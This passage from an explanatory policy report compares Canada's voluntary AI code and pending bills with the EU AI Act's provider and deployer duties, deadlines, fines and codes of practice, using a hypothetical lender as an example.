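The strategy also includes a Canada Trusted AI Certification program to help people identify trustworthy products. This could help deployers more than the code does, because a small firm could look for a certificate instead of questioning a vendor. The government has yet to explain what a product would have to pass, who would test it, or whether a certificate would still apply after a buyer connected the product to its own data. In the same strategy, the government promises $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly to evaluate AI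 models openly, and renewed funding for work on AI standards.

### Two bills before Parliament

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* describes its main part as one of the first Canadian statutes to place direct safety duties on AI chatbot operators. ISED says in its consultation paper that the bill would address chatbots that deceptively pose as humans or licensed professionals, encourage emotional dependency, or promote self-harm, violence or suicide. Penalties could reach $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and fines for offences could reach $20 million or 5%.

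The bill would place duties on the "operator", a term that matches neither "developer" nor "deployer". A model developer that runs its own popular chatbot would have duties because it operates the chatbot, whoever trained the model. The bill would therefore cover some companies that haven't signed the code. BD&P's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons* (2026) notes that future regulations will largely decide which services fall under the bill. The lender's assistant looks too small and too specialised to qualify, but the lender can't be certain until the regulations exist.

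The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) justifies the bill on the grounds that voluntary action by digital services has not kept pace with online harms. That reasoning fits awkwardly with the government's continued reliance on a voluntary AI code. It concerns platforms and young users, not the AI code, but it would be odd if voluntary commitments worked much better for lending or hiring.

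As of 5 December 2026, the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments to follow in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so some version will probably pass. One witness, law professor Emily Laidlaw, asked that the bill list what operators' safety plans must address, including addictive design and interactive safeguards.

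Bill C-36 matters more to ordinary deployers. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, introduced it on 15 June 2026. It is the third attempt in six years to reform federal privacy law for businesses, according to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026). An earlier attempt, Bill C-27, contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* notes that the new bill has no equivalent. But the bill would require more openness about how automated systems use personal information to make significant decisions about people. The lender's scoring tool would very likely come under that rule, and the duty would fall on the lender because it is the one using the applicant's information.

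Bill C-36, which would allow penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, was still waiting for Parliament's fall session on 19 September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*. Geist (2026), in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, considers the bill unlikely to improve the transparency of automated decisions before at least 2030, so deployers may have a long wait even if it passes soon.

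Ontario's Working for Workers Four Act already sets a narrower rule, requiring provincially regulated employers to disclose that they use AI to screen, assess or select job applicants. These employers therefore have a legal duty of their own when they buy an AI hiring tool, whether or not they or the vendor have signed the federal code.

### The 2026 consultation

The Government of Canada (2026) also consulted the public from 23 July to 23 September on what AI transparency it should require. The consultation covered AI-generated content, interactions with AI systems, information about those systems, serious incidents and AI agents. ISED asked who should provide the information in each area. It named developers and deployers as candidates for the first four areas but named no candidates for AI agents.

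ISED has begun to consider this split more carefully than it did in the code. It observes that the firm operating a system often sees a failure first, while the developer may be better placed to find the cause and fix it for every customer. The code's monitoring and database measures follow the same logic, but ISED now asks whether firms should also report incidents to a regulator or some other body. It also raises a problem that the 2023 text left out, which is how to define an incident serious enough to report without generating too many reports of trivial ones.

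Geist's submission proposed an AI Transparency Act that would make AI companies publish their policies on safety and on when they escalate dangerous cases. They would also have to disclose information about the works in their training data and report yearly on government demands for user data. These duties would mostly fall on the companies that build and run major AI services. Deployers would have few new duties and would benefit from some of the information.

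The consultation does not yet commit the government to anything. ISED has promised a report on what it heard, and the law firm Miller Thomson (2026) expects the result could range from legislation or procurement rules to another voluntary code.

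## What the EU AI Act requires of each

The hypothetical lender has customers in the EU, so some binding AI duties apply to it whatever Ottawa decides. The number depends on the system it uses. A deployer of an ordinary tool, such as a meeting summariser, has few duties under the EU AI Act. It must avoid the uses the Act bans, help its staff understand the tool and label certain kinds of content. The EU has postponed the heavier duties, which apply to high-risk systems.

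The amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, has two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses in eight areas, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The duties are largely the same for both groups but start on different dates.

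### What providers of high-risk systems owe

The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties, and many of them apply before the sale. Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until it judges the rest acceptable. It must also test the system before launch against metrics and thresholds set in advance. For example, the vendor of a credit-scoring tool might decide that the tool may wrongly reject at most 5% of reliable borrowers. The Act contains no such figures, so providers choose their own, which must suit the system's intended purpose.

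Article 9 covers only the risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a customer's staff reject everyone who scores below a cutoff without reading their files, the provider can do little more than warn against it.

Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to correct them. They must also account for the place and setting in which customers will use the system. A vendor that trained its tool only on Canadian borrowers would struggle to meet this requirement for applicants in Portugal.

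The provider then writes technical documentation showing how the system meets the requirements, and keeps it for ten years after the system reaches the market. It must build the system to log events automatically and to let the people supervising it interpret an output, override it or stop the system. It must also give customers instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the known circumstances that create risks and the oversight measures. Where appropriate, the instructions also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

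Before selling a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment. It does this itself for every stand-alone use except biometrics. It must then sign a declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and, in most cases, register the system in an EU database. Buyers may not realise that a CE mark on a hiring tool doesn't mean anyone outside the vendor has tested it.

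The provider's duties continue after the sale. It must collect and analyse data on how the system performs, some of it from deployers, and correct, withdraw or recall a system that no longer complies. It must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Reports are usually due within 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident, but within ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

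### What deployers of high-risk systems owe

Article 26 lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Assigning oversight to a junior clerk who can see a score but may not overrule it would not satisfy this rule.

A deployer that controls the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Article 4a, added by the July 2026 amendments, may help with this. It allows deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must record why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data afterwards. Deployers are not required to run such a bias check.

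Deployers must also monitor the system. If a deployer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and promptly tell the provider or distributor and the authority. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor, and the authority. A deployer that can't reach the provider must take over the provider's reporting. Under Canada's code, a manager reports harm only to the developer and can restrict use instead of reporting.

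Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by such a decision can also require the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

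Deployers that are public authorities must also register their use of most Annex III systems and may not use one that its provider has not registered. Deployers that are financial institutions subject to governance rules under EU financial services law meet the monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Runs a risk management process for the system's whole life | Follows the instructions; some deployers assess the impact on fundamental rights |
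| Data | Checks the quality, representativeness and bias of training and test data | Checks input data that it controls |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can override and stop it | Appoints competent people with authority to do so |
| Proof of compliance | Writes documentation, assesses conformity, applies the CE mark, registers the system | Registers its use, if it is a public authority |
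| Logs | Builds in logging; keeps logs under its control for six months or more | Keeps logs under its control for six months or more |
| Monitoring | Collects and analyses performance data from the market | Watches the system in use and informs the provider |
| Serious incidents | Reports to the authority, usually within 15 days, then investigates | Immediately tells the provider, then the authority |
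| People affected | Gives deployers the information they need to explain outputs | Informs workers and people subject to decisions; explains decisions on request |

### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. Public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, must do one for any Annex III system except those in critical infrastructure. Other deployers must do one only if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

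Under this rule, a city council that ranks job applicants with software must assess the impact on their rights, but a supermarket chain that buys the same software for the same use does not have to. A public hospital must do an assessment for software that triages emergency patients, but not for a diagnostic device that is high-risk only because of the laws on medical devices. A bank must do one for its credit scoring but not for its fraud detection, which Annex III excludes. Some private firms can't be sure whether the rule covers them, because Article 3 doesn't define "public services". A private clinic that treats publicly funded patients probably provides them.

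In the assessment, the deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It also describes the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template that the European Commission's AI Office must supply. The duty applies to the first use, but the deployer must update anything that changes. In similar cases, it can rely on earlier assessments. Since the amendments, it can also reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment it has already done.

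The assessment draws on facts that only the deployer has, such as how many of the lender's applicants are recent immigrants and what its staff do with a borderline score. Ordinary private employers are exempt, so no one has to assess the rights impact of a supermarket's own hiring procedures. The same reasoning would apply to the supermarket, so the exemption looks like a concession on cost.

### Chatbots, deepfakes and published text

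Article 50 applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. It divides transparency duties between the provider and the deployer according to what the system does.

Article 50 requires providers to design any AI system that talks directly to people so that it informs them they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Canada's code gives the same task to the manager. If a software company had sold the Toronto dealership's chatbot, Quinn, under its own name in the EU, that company would have had to build in the notice. This suits a market where one supplier serves thousands of shops, because one design decision covers them all. But Article 50 gives the shop no matching duty, so a shop that switched the notice off might breach consumer law without breaching Article 50. Providers would therefore be wise to make the notice hard to remove.

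Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. Read literally, this duty applies to the lender, because it is probably the provider of its own assistant. In practice, the lender would depend on whatever marking the model developer builds in.

Deployers have to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the lender advertised with an artificial video of a well-known actor, it would have to label the video, no matter who made the software. For an obviously artistic or satirical work, a discreet disclosure is enough.

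Deployers must also disclose that text is AI-generated when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most companies can easily meet that exception, so the rule will mainly affect sites that publish AI-generated news without human review.

A deployer that uses AI to infer emotions from voices or faces must tell the people exposed to it. A call centre could lawfully analyse its customers' emotions this way if it told them, but it could not do the same to its staff, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

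### AI literacy

The literacy duty in Article 4 covers providers and deployers of every AI system. From February 2025, they had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff and contractors working with AI had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use it in an informed way. Under the amended article, they must take measures to "support the development" of literacy, but do not have to guarantee a specific level for any individual.

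The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act, justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm and burdened small ones most. The new wording is very hard to breach, since a firm that ran one short course a year could say it had supported its staff's development. Firms still have to consider what their staff already know and whom the system affects, so a lender would be unwise to give its credit officers the same half-hour training video as its marketing team.

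### Fines for each role

Providers and deployers face the same maximum fines. Breaking the provider's duties in Article 16, the deployer's duties in Article 26 or either's duties in Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for a banned practice, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority false or incomplete information. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for misusing a hiring tool it bought from another company.

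For smaller firms, the maximum fine is the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. The amendments extended this relief, except for banned practices, to "small mid-cap" companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as firms too large to count as small or medium-sized, with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. If the lender has 400 employees and a turnover of €80 million, its maximum fine for breaching Article 26 would be 3% of turnover, or €2.4 million. Without the amendments, it would be €15 million. The maximum for a banned practice would still be €35 million.

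The list of €15 million offences omits Article 4 on AI literacy and Article 27 on impact assessments. Member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so a deployer that skips its assessment may still be penalised, but the amount depends on national law. When setting a fine, authorities consider matters such as the harm done, whether the firm acted deliberately, and whether it reported the problem itself.

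National authorities supervise most deployers. The AI Office alone supervises most systems that a model developer builds on its own general-purpose model, but a company using such a developer's chatbot remains under its national authority unless it belongs to the developer's corporate group. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to an authority.

### What binds a deployer in December 2026

The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk rules would otherwise have started less than a week later.

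| Rule | Who owes it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material |
| AI literacy | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | Providers | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
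| Disclosing deepfakes, some published text and emotion recognition | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone uses, including Articles 26 and 27 | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

On 5 December 2026, the AI Act does not require a private company that uses AI to rank job applicants to notify them, appoint anyone to oversee the ranking or keep the logs. The company must still respect the Act's bans and train its staff. EU data protection law also continues to apply, as do any national rules that give workers more protection.

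The bans affect ordinary deployers more than their titles suggest. One covers systems that exploit a person's social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that pushed expensive loans on customers already in debt might be covered. Another covers scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated context, which should deter lenders from judging applicants by their social media posts.

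A few articles on high-risk systems were not postponed, including Article 86 on explanations and Article 73 on incident reports. They have formally applied since August 2026, but they probably have no effect yet because Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not apply until December 2027.

### The argument over the delay

The European Parliament and Council defend the delay by arguing that applying the rules on time, before technical standards and national authorities were in place, would have raised costs sharply and put the rules' effective application at risk. A provider required to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" might spend heavily on the wrong tests if no standard defined that level, and a deployer required to report an incident might find no authority ready to receive the report.

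The argument against the delay is that people go without the protection in the meantime. If the lender scores 500 applicants in the EU each month, it will score 8,000 people during the 16-month delay without having to inform them under the Act. The delay also penalises firms that prepared for August 2026 and rewards those that waited, which may encourage companies to bet on another postponement. To prevent that, the lawmakers want the Commission to have its supporting measures ready in time. But the Commission's guidance on post-market monitoring isn't due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

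The European Parliament and Council describe the standards as technical solutions for providers, and an employer needs no technical standard to tell applicants that software ranks them. Deployers' oversight and monitoring duties are different, because Article 26 ties them to instructions that providers don't yet have to write. The delay therefore seems justified for providers and for the deployer duties that depend on providers' instructions, but much less so for the simple duties to inform workers and applicants, which the EU could have kept on schedule.

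Article 111(2), a less noticed rule, may matter more than the new dates. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the start date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The lawmakers explain that selling a single unit before that date is enough for this exemption to cover every later unit of the same type and model. A vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and still be selling it unchanged in 2030, and neither the vendor nor its customers would owe the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

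The exemption spares firms from rebuilding systems they bought in good faith. But it works against the law's safety aims by giving vendors a reason to rush products out before the deadline and avoid improving them afterwards.

### The lender's scoring tool

The high-risk duties for the lender's tool, which falls under Annex III, begin on 2 December 2027. The vendor can't use the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, because it never covers a system that profiles people, and credit scoring almost certainly counts as profiling.

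The lender currently has few duties under the Act for the scoring tool. It should train its credit officers to understand the scores, and it should keep unrelated social behaviour out of the scores. Its duties for the assistant are already heavier. It is probably the assistant's provider, so since August it has had to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI.

Whether the two companies must comply in December 2027 depends partly on the vendor. If it first sold this version in the EU in 2025 and doesn't change the design, Article 111(2) would exempt both companies. But vendors normally retrain credit models as the economy changes, and retraining on newer data might or might not count as a "significant change" in design, which would end the exemption. The Act does not define that term. Orrick summarises the test as whether someone has "substantially modified" the system, but the Act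 defines substantial modification separately and uses different words here. The exemption could also fail if the vendor has only ever sold the tool in Canada, since the tool must have reached the EU market or gone into service there. The lender would be safer planning to comply.

The lender should start with the fundamental rights impact assessment, which Article 27 requires of every deployer that scores creditworthiness. The assessment would record that the lender scores about 500 EU applicants a month, all year round, and that a low score can lead to a refusal or a higher interest rate. It would name the groups most at risk, perhaps young people and recent immigrants, whose short credit histories give the tool little data. It would also explain who reviews refusals and how applicants can complain. If the tool is already in use when the duty begins, it would be safer to finish the assessment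 by 2 December 2027, although Article 27 refers only to first use.

From then on, the lender would tell EU applicants that it uses the tool, give its credit officers the authority to overrule scores, and check the data it feeds in. An income recorded in Canadian dollars but read as euros, for example, would distort any score based on it. The lender would keep the logs for six months, or longer if the tool's purpose requires it, and explain the AI's part in a refusal to any applicant who asks. The relief for financial institutions would help only if the lender is subject to EU financial services law, for example through a subsidiary licensed in Ireland. The financial regulator would then normally supervise its use of the tool too.

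The vendor has more duties than the lender, and must meet most of them before it can sell a tool that the rules cover. It needs data that represent European borrowers, accuracy figures, documentation, instructions, logging and a quality management system. It must assess the tool's conformity itself, apply the CE mark and register the tool. A vendor based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The lender can look the tool up in the EU database, which is public for credit scoring, and ask for the instructions well before December 2027. A vendor that can't supply draft instructions by the summer will probably be late.

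If in May 2028 the lender found the tool rejecting reliable applicants of one nationality far more often than those of other nationalities, it would have to suspend the tool and tell the vendor and the authority. If the pattern breached EU discrimination law, it would also be a serious incident, and the vendor's 15-day reporting deadline might run from the day the lender found out. If the lender then took ten days to tell the vendor, the vendor could have only five days left to report it.

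## Codes for model developers, and the EU labelling code with a part for deployers

The EU AI Act sets out many duties in general terms, so firms often need more detail before they can act on them. For general-purpose models and AI-generated content, lawmakers left that detail to codes of practice, which independent experts write and firms may choose to sign. Only model providers have a reason to sign the code on general-purpose models. The code on AI-generated content has separate sections and signatory lists for providers and deployers. Canada's code also covers both roles, but ISED's list doesn't show which role each signatory took on.

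### The code for general-purpose models

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. According to the Commission, thirteen experts wrote it with contributions from more than 1,400 participants. Its three chapters correspond to duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act.

| Chapter | Which providers it covers | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers of general-purpose models | Document the model, using a standard form, for authorities and for firms that build on it |
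| Copyright | All providers of general-purpose models | Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law |
| Safety and Security | Providers of models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack |

The Safety and Security chapter applies to few companies because it covers only models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model in the lender's fine-tuning example took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer would probably need only the other two chapters.

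The Transparency chapter is the most useful to firms further down the chain. The lender can expect documentation for its assistant's model because it built a system on that model, but a firm that only uses a finished product can't expect the same from the model's developer. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation duties don't apply to models with public weights and a free, open-source licence, unless they pose systemic risk.

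Euronews reported 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Accexible, a company on an earlier list, is no longer included. The Commission gives no reasons for such changes, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which was written for the most dangerous models (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It rejected the chapters on documentation and copyright, and TechInformed quoted its complaint of "overreach" in them. None of the best-known Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot,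 is on the list of signatories, although many deployers use their models.

### What signing gives a company in law

The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for companies that follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Signing a code doesn't give a company that presumption, but Article 53(4), in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets providers rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until such a standard is published. Article 55(2) repeats the rule for models with systemic risk.

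A company that follows a code can offer that fact as evidence of compliance, but an authority may still find it insufficient. The EU's labelling code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission promotes the code as a "legally certain" route, which is a little stronger than the code's text supports.

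Signatories mostly get easier supervision. The European Commission focuses on whether they keep their commitments, while companies that stay out must report their own measures to the AI Office and explain why these are enough. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the code. These companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face smaller fines too. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for that chapter, so xAI has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright another way.

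A company that refuses to sign the code therefore still has to measure itself against it. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That overstates the pressure, since Meta has not signed, but the code is not voluntary in the way Canada's is, because the regulator also uses it to assess companies that haven't signed.

Signing the code adds no duties under the Act. A signatory that breaks a commitment hasn't automatically broken the law, though it will need other evidence that it complies. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That year ended on 2 August 2026, and breaches of the Act's duties can now lead to fines. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

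Beyond accepting a code as adequate, the Commission may approve it by implementing act, which gives it general validity across the EU. If a code turns out to be inadequate, the Commission may write common rules itself, so companies that don't want that have a good reason to help draft the code.

### The White House accord

In the United States, a handful of large companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI in general. The accord therefore isn't limited to future superhuman systems.

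The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, like those the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, but it now has deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired on time may therefore start work a month before those standards are settled.

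These commitments cover how six companies organise and check themselves, and none is addressed to deployers. A bank that rents a model from one of the six would benefit indirectly if the auditors found a weakness and the company fixed it. The bank would benefit more from reading the audit, but the commitments with deadlines don't include sharing the results with customers.

### The EU code on AI-generated content

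The EU's labelling code is much closer to a deployer's daily work. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that the code is adequate for showing compliance with the Article 50 duties on AI-generated content.

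Firms had little time to prepare. The Commission published its final guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began (Reed Smith, *Always read the label*).

A firm can sign the section for providers, the section for deployers, or both. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that a firm must accept every commitment in a section it signs. A firm therefore can't leave out the difficult parts and still advertise its signature.

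### What providers commit to

Section 1 has four commitments: mark the output of generative systems, provide a way to detect the marks, make both work well enough, and test them.

Bontcheva and colleagues found no marking technique good enough on its own for most content, so signatories normally use two. They attach digitally signed metadata recording that a file is AI-generated, and embed a watermark that people can't perceive but software can detect. Metadata is easily lost when someone takes a screenshot, but the watermark is meant to survive screenshots, cropping, compression and printing as far as the technology allows.

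Plain text is harder to mark. It can't carry metadata, so a watermark is the only required layer, and text shorter than 200 tokens doesn't need one. Many of the lender's chatbot replies would be that short.

Signatories must let people check content for marks free of charge, although firms with fewer than a million monthly users may charge someone who sends very large numbers of requests. Signatories may restrict detection in plain text to experts such as researchers and journalists because the results are less reliable. By 2 February 2027, they must make their detection tools work with one another to some degree. Until then, a person with a suspicious video may have to try each company's tool.

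The lender is probably the provider of its assistant, so it could sign this section. The code lets it rely on the model developer's marking and test results instead of creating its own watermark. The lender would still be responsible for its own system if the developer's watermark failed. Before signing, it should find out whether the developer marks text at all.

### What deployers commit to

Section 2 also has four commitments, and they apply only to deepfakes and to AI-written text on matters of public interest.

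| Commitment | What a signatory must do | What remains optional |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose deepfakes and published text | Show an icon or label with the letters "AI", visible at first exposure without any clicking; use a spoken notice where nothing can be shown | Adding the word "generated" or "modified"; explaining what the AI changed |
| Run internal processes | Document how it labels content, make relevant staff aware of the rules, review well-founded reports of missing labels and correct errors | Publishing its labelling method; offering a channel for such reports |
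| Disclose artistic and similar works suitably | Use the same label in a less intrusive place, such as the opening credits or next to the video | Choosing the exact place |
| Review published text | Have a policy for human review, name whoever holds editorial responsibility and publish contact details | Recording how each text was reviewed |

The effort varies by firm, so a bakery doesn't need the same procedures as a broadcaster. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can use their existing procedures.

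The EU offers free icons for the label. When researchers tested designs in several member states, versions with a clear word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer than those without. Yet the code only encourages signatories to add a word, and "AI" alone is enough, which is odd given the evidence. A deployer that wants viewers to understand the label should use the longer version.

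### The two exceptions

The lighter disclosure rule for deepfakes in artistic and similar works applies only if the nature of the work is evident to the audience. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this strictly. A film with a digitally de-aged actor qualifies, but a realistic synthetic influencer who demonstrates a sponsored product does not. An advertisement can qualify if it is evidently fiction, but a deepfake that both informs and entertains needs the ordinary label.

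The exception for human-reviewed text applies only if the review covers the substance. Somebody who knows the subject must at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling or having a second AI system edit the text doesn't count. The exception also lapses if anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. A newsroom that uses AI to summarize its approved articles would have to review the summaries too to keep the exception.

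### An advertisement with a synthetic presenter

Suppose the lender makes a 30-second video for customers in Portugal in which a woman at a desk explains the terms of a personal loan. She looks real, but a video generator created her, and she resembles no particular person.

The lender must first establish who the deployer is. If its own marketing team made the video, the lender is the deployer, even though it is based in Canada, because it chose to show the advertisement in the EU. Hiring a freelancer to operate the software under the lender's control would not change that. If the lender commissioned an agency and let it decide whether and how to use AI, the agency would be the deployer and would have to add the label. A lender that told the agency to use a synthetic presenter falls between these cases. Because it made a decision about the use of AI, it would be wise to assume that it has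 the duty too.

The next question is whether the presenter is a deepfake. The Act's definition refers to content that resembles "existing" people, and this woman doesn't exist. But the Commission's guidelines include anyone who could plausibly exist, and give realistic AI-generated personas as an example. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "existing", and a company could challenge it because the guidelines don't bind the courts. Few lenders, though, would want to go to court to avoid putting a small icon in a video. The lender's good intentions wouldn't help either, because the test is whether the video would falsely appear authentic, including to older viewers or others who are easier to mislead.

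The advertisement would need no label if talking mice explained the loan, because nobody would think they were real. It probably wouldn't need one either if it showed a real employee in front of an AI-generated office, as long as the background didn't mislead viewers about the loan. But the artistic exception is unlikely to cover the presenter explaining loan terms, because she is there to inform and to sell.

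The lender puts the "AI generated" icon in the video itself, for example in the top right corner, from the first frame. The code requires a label at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals. In a video this short, it is simplest to leave the icon on screen throughout, so that it also appears in any ten-second clip someone shares. A sentence in the website's terms of use would not be enough, nor would the video generator's watermark, which viewers can't see.

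For a radio version with a cloned voice, the lender would open with a short spoken notice in Portuguese or English. It should also agree with the broadcaster and the websites carrying the advertisement that they will keep the label. Those companies are not deployers if they only distribute the video.

The label doesn't make the advertisement lawful in other respects. If the presenter quotes a misleading interest rate, consumer law still applies. If she resembles a real person, the lender may need that person's consent.

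Suppose the campaign also includes an AI-written article on the lender's website about rising household debt. The rule for text generally doesn't cover ordinary advertising copy, but it probably covers this article, because household debt is a financial topic of public debate. The lender can either label the article, or publish contact details for whoever is responsible for it and have a credit specialist check the facts. Most firms will presumably prefer the second option, since a label might put readers off.

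All of this applies whether or not the lender signs. By signing, it would also commit to the internal processes, and in return authorities would check it against the code. If it makes two such videos a year, it could reasonably use the free icon and follow the placement rules without signing. It might have to explain its practice in more detail if an authority asked, but its gap analysis would be short. Signing is more attractive for an agency that makes hundreds of videos in several countries, because every national authority recognises the same code.

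Dentsu, an advertising group, signed the EU labelling code. In an August 2026 press release, it said it would work with clients to label "certain" AI-generated content and would develop workflows and staff training. It is too early to tell how consistently its campaigns carry the label.

### Who signed which section

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Section 1 had 103 signatories and Section 2 had 219, so 56 signed both.

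| Signed | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' section only | 47 | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia |
| Deployers' section only | 163 | Bulgari, Dentsu, Fastweb, Iberdrola, National Bank of Romania |
| Both sections | 56 | Black Forest Labs, Getty Images, Lenovo, Lufthansa, Resemble.ai |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI declined to sign Canada's code but signed the EU labelling code. The most likely explanation is that EU law requires them to mark their output anyway, and the code offers a recognised way to do so. Even Meta, which rejected the general-purpose code, accepted the marking rules. Amazon, IBM and xAI have not signed the labelling code.

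The deployers' list is long compared with Canada's, where only about eight signatories are clearly deployers. It includes Greek and Lithuanian news sites, seven McCann advertising agencies in south-eastern Europe, a Romanian county council and the European Court of Auditors. Many of the others appear to be small marketing firms or consultancies, and some sell advice on AI compliance, so signing is useful publicity for them. An insurer and a central bank have signed, but apparently no commercial lender has. The 219 organisations are still very few compared with the number that publish AI-generated material in the EU.

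### Why most codes address developers

Part of the reason is that only a few companies train the most capable models, so officials can meet with all of them together, and a fix in one model reaches every customer. Deployers are too numerous for that, and their work varies so much that a single code for all of them tends to become vague, as the measures for managers in Canada's code show. Asking a hospital and a car dealership to "assess foreseeable harms" is sensible, but it doesn't specify what either should do.

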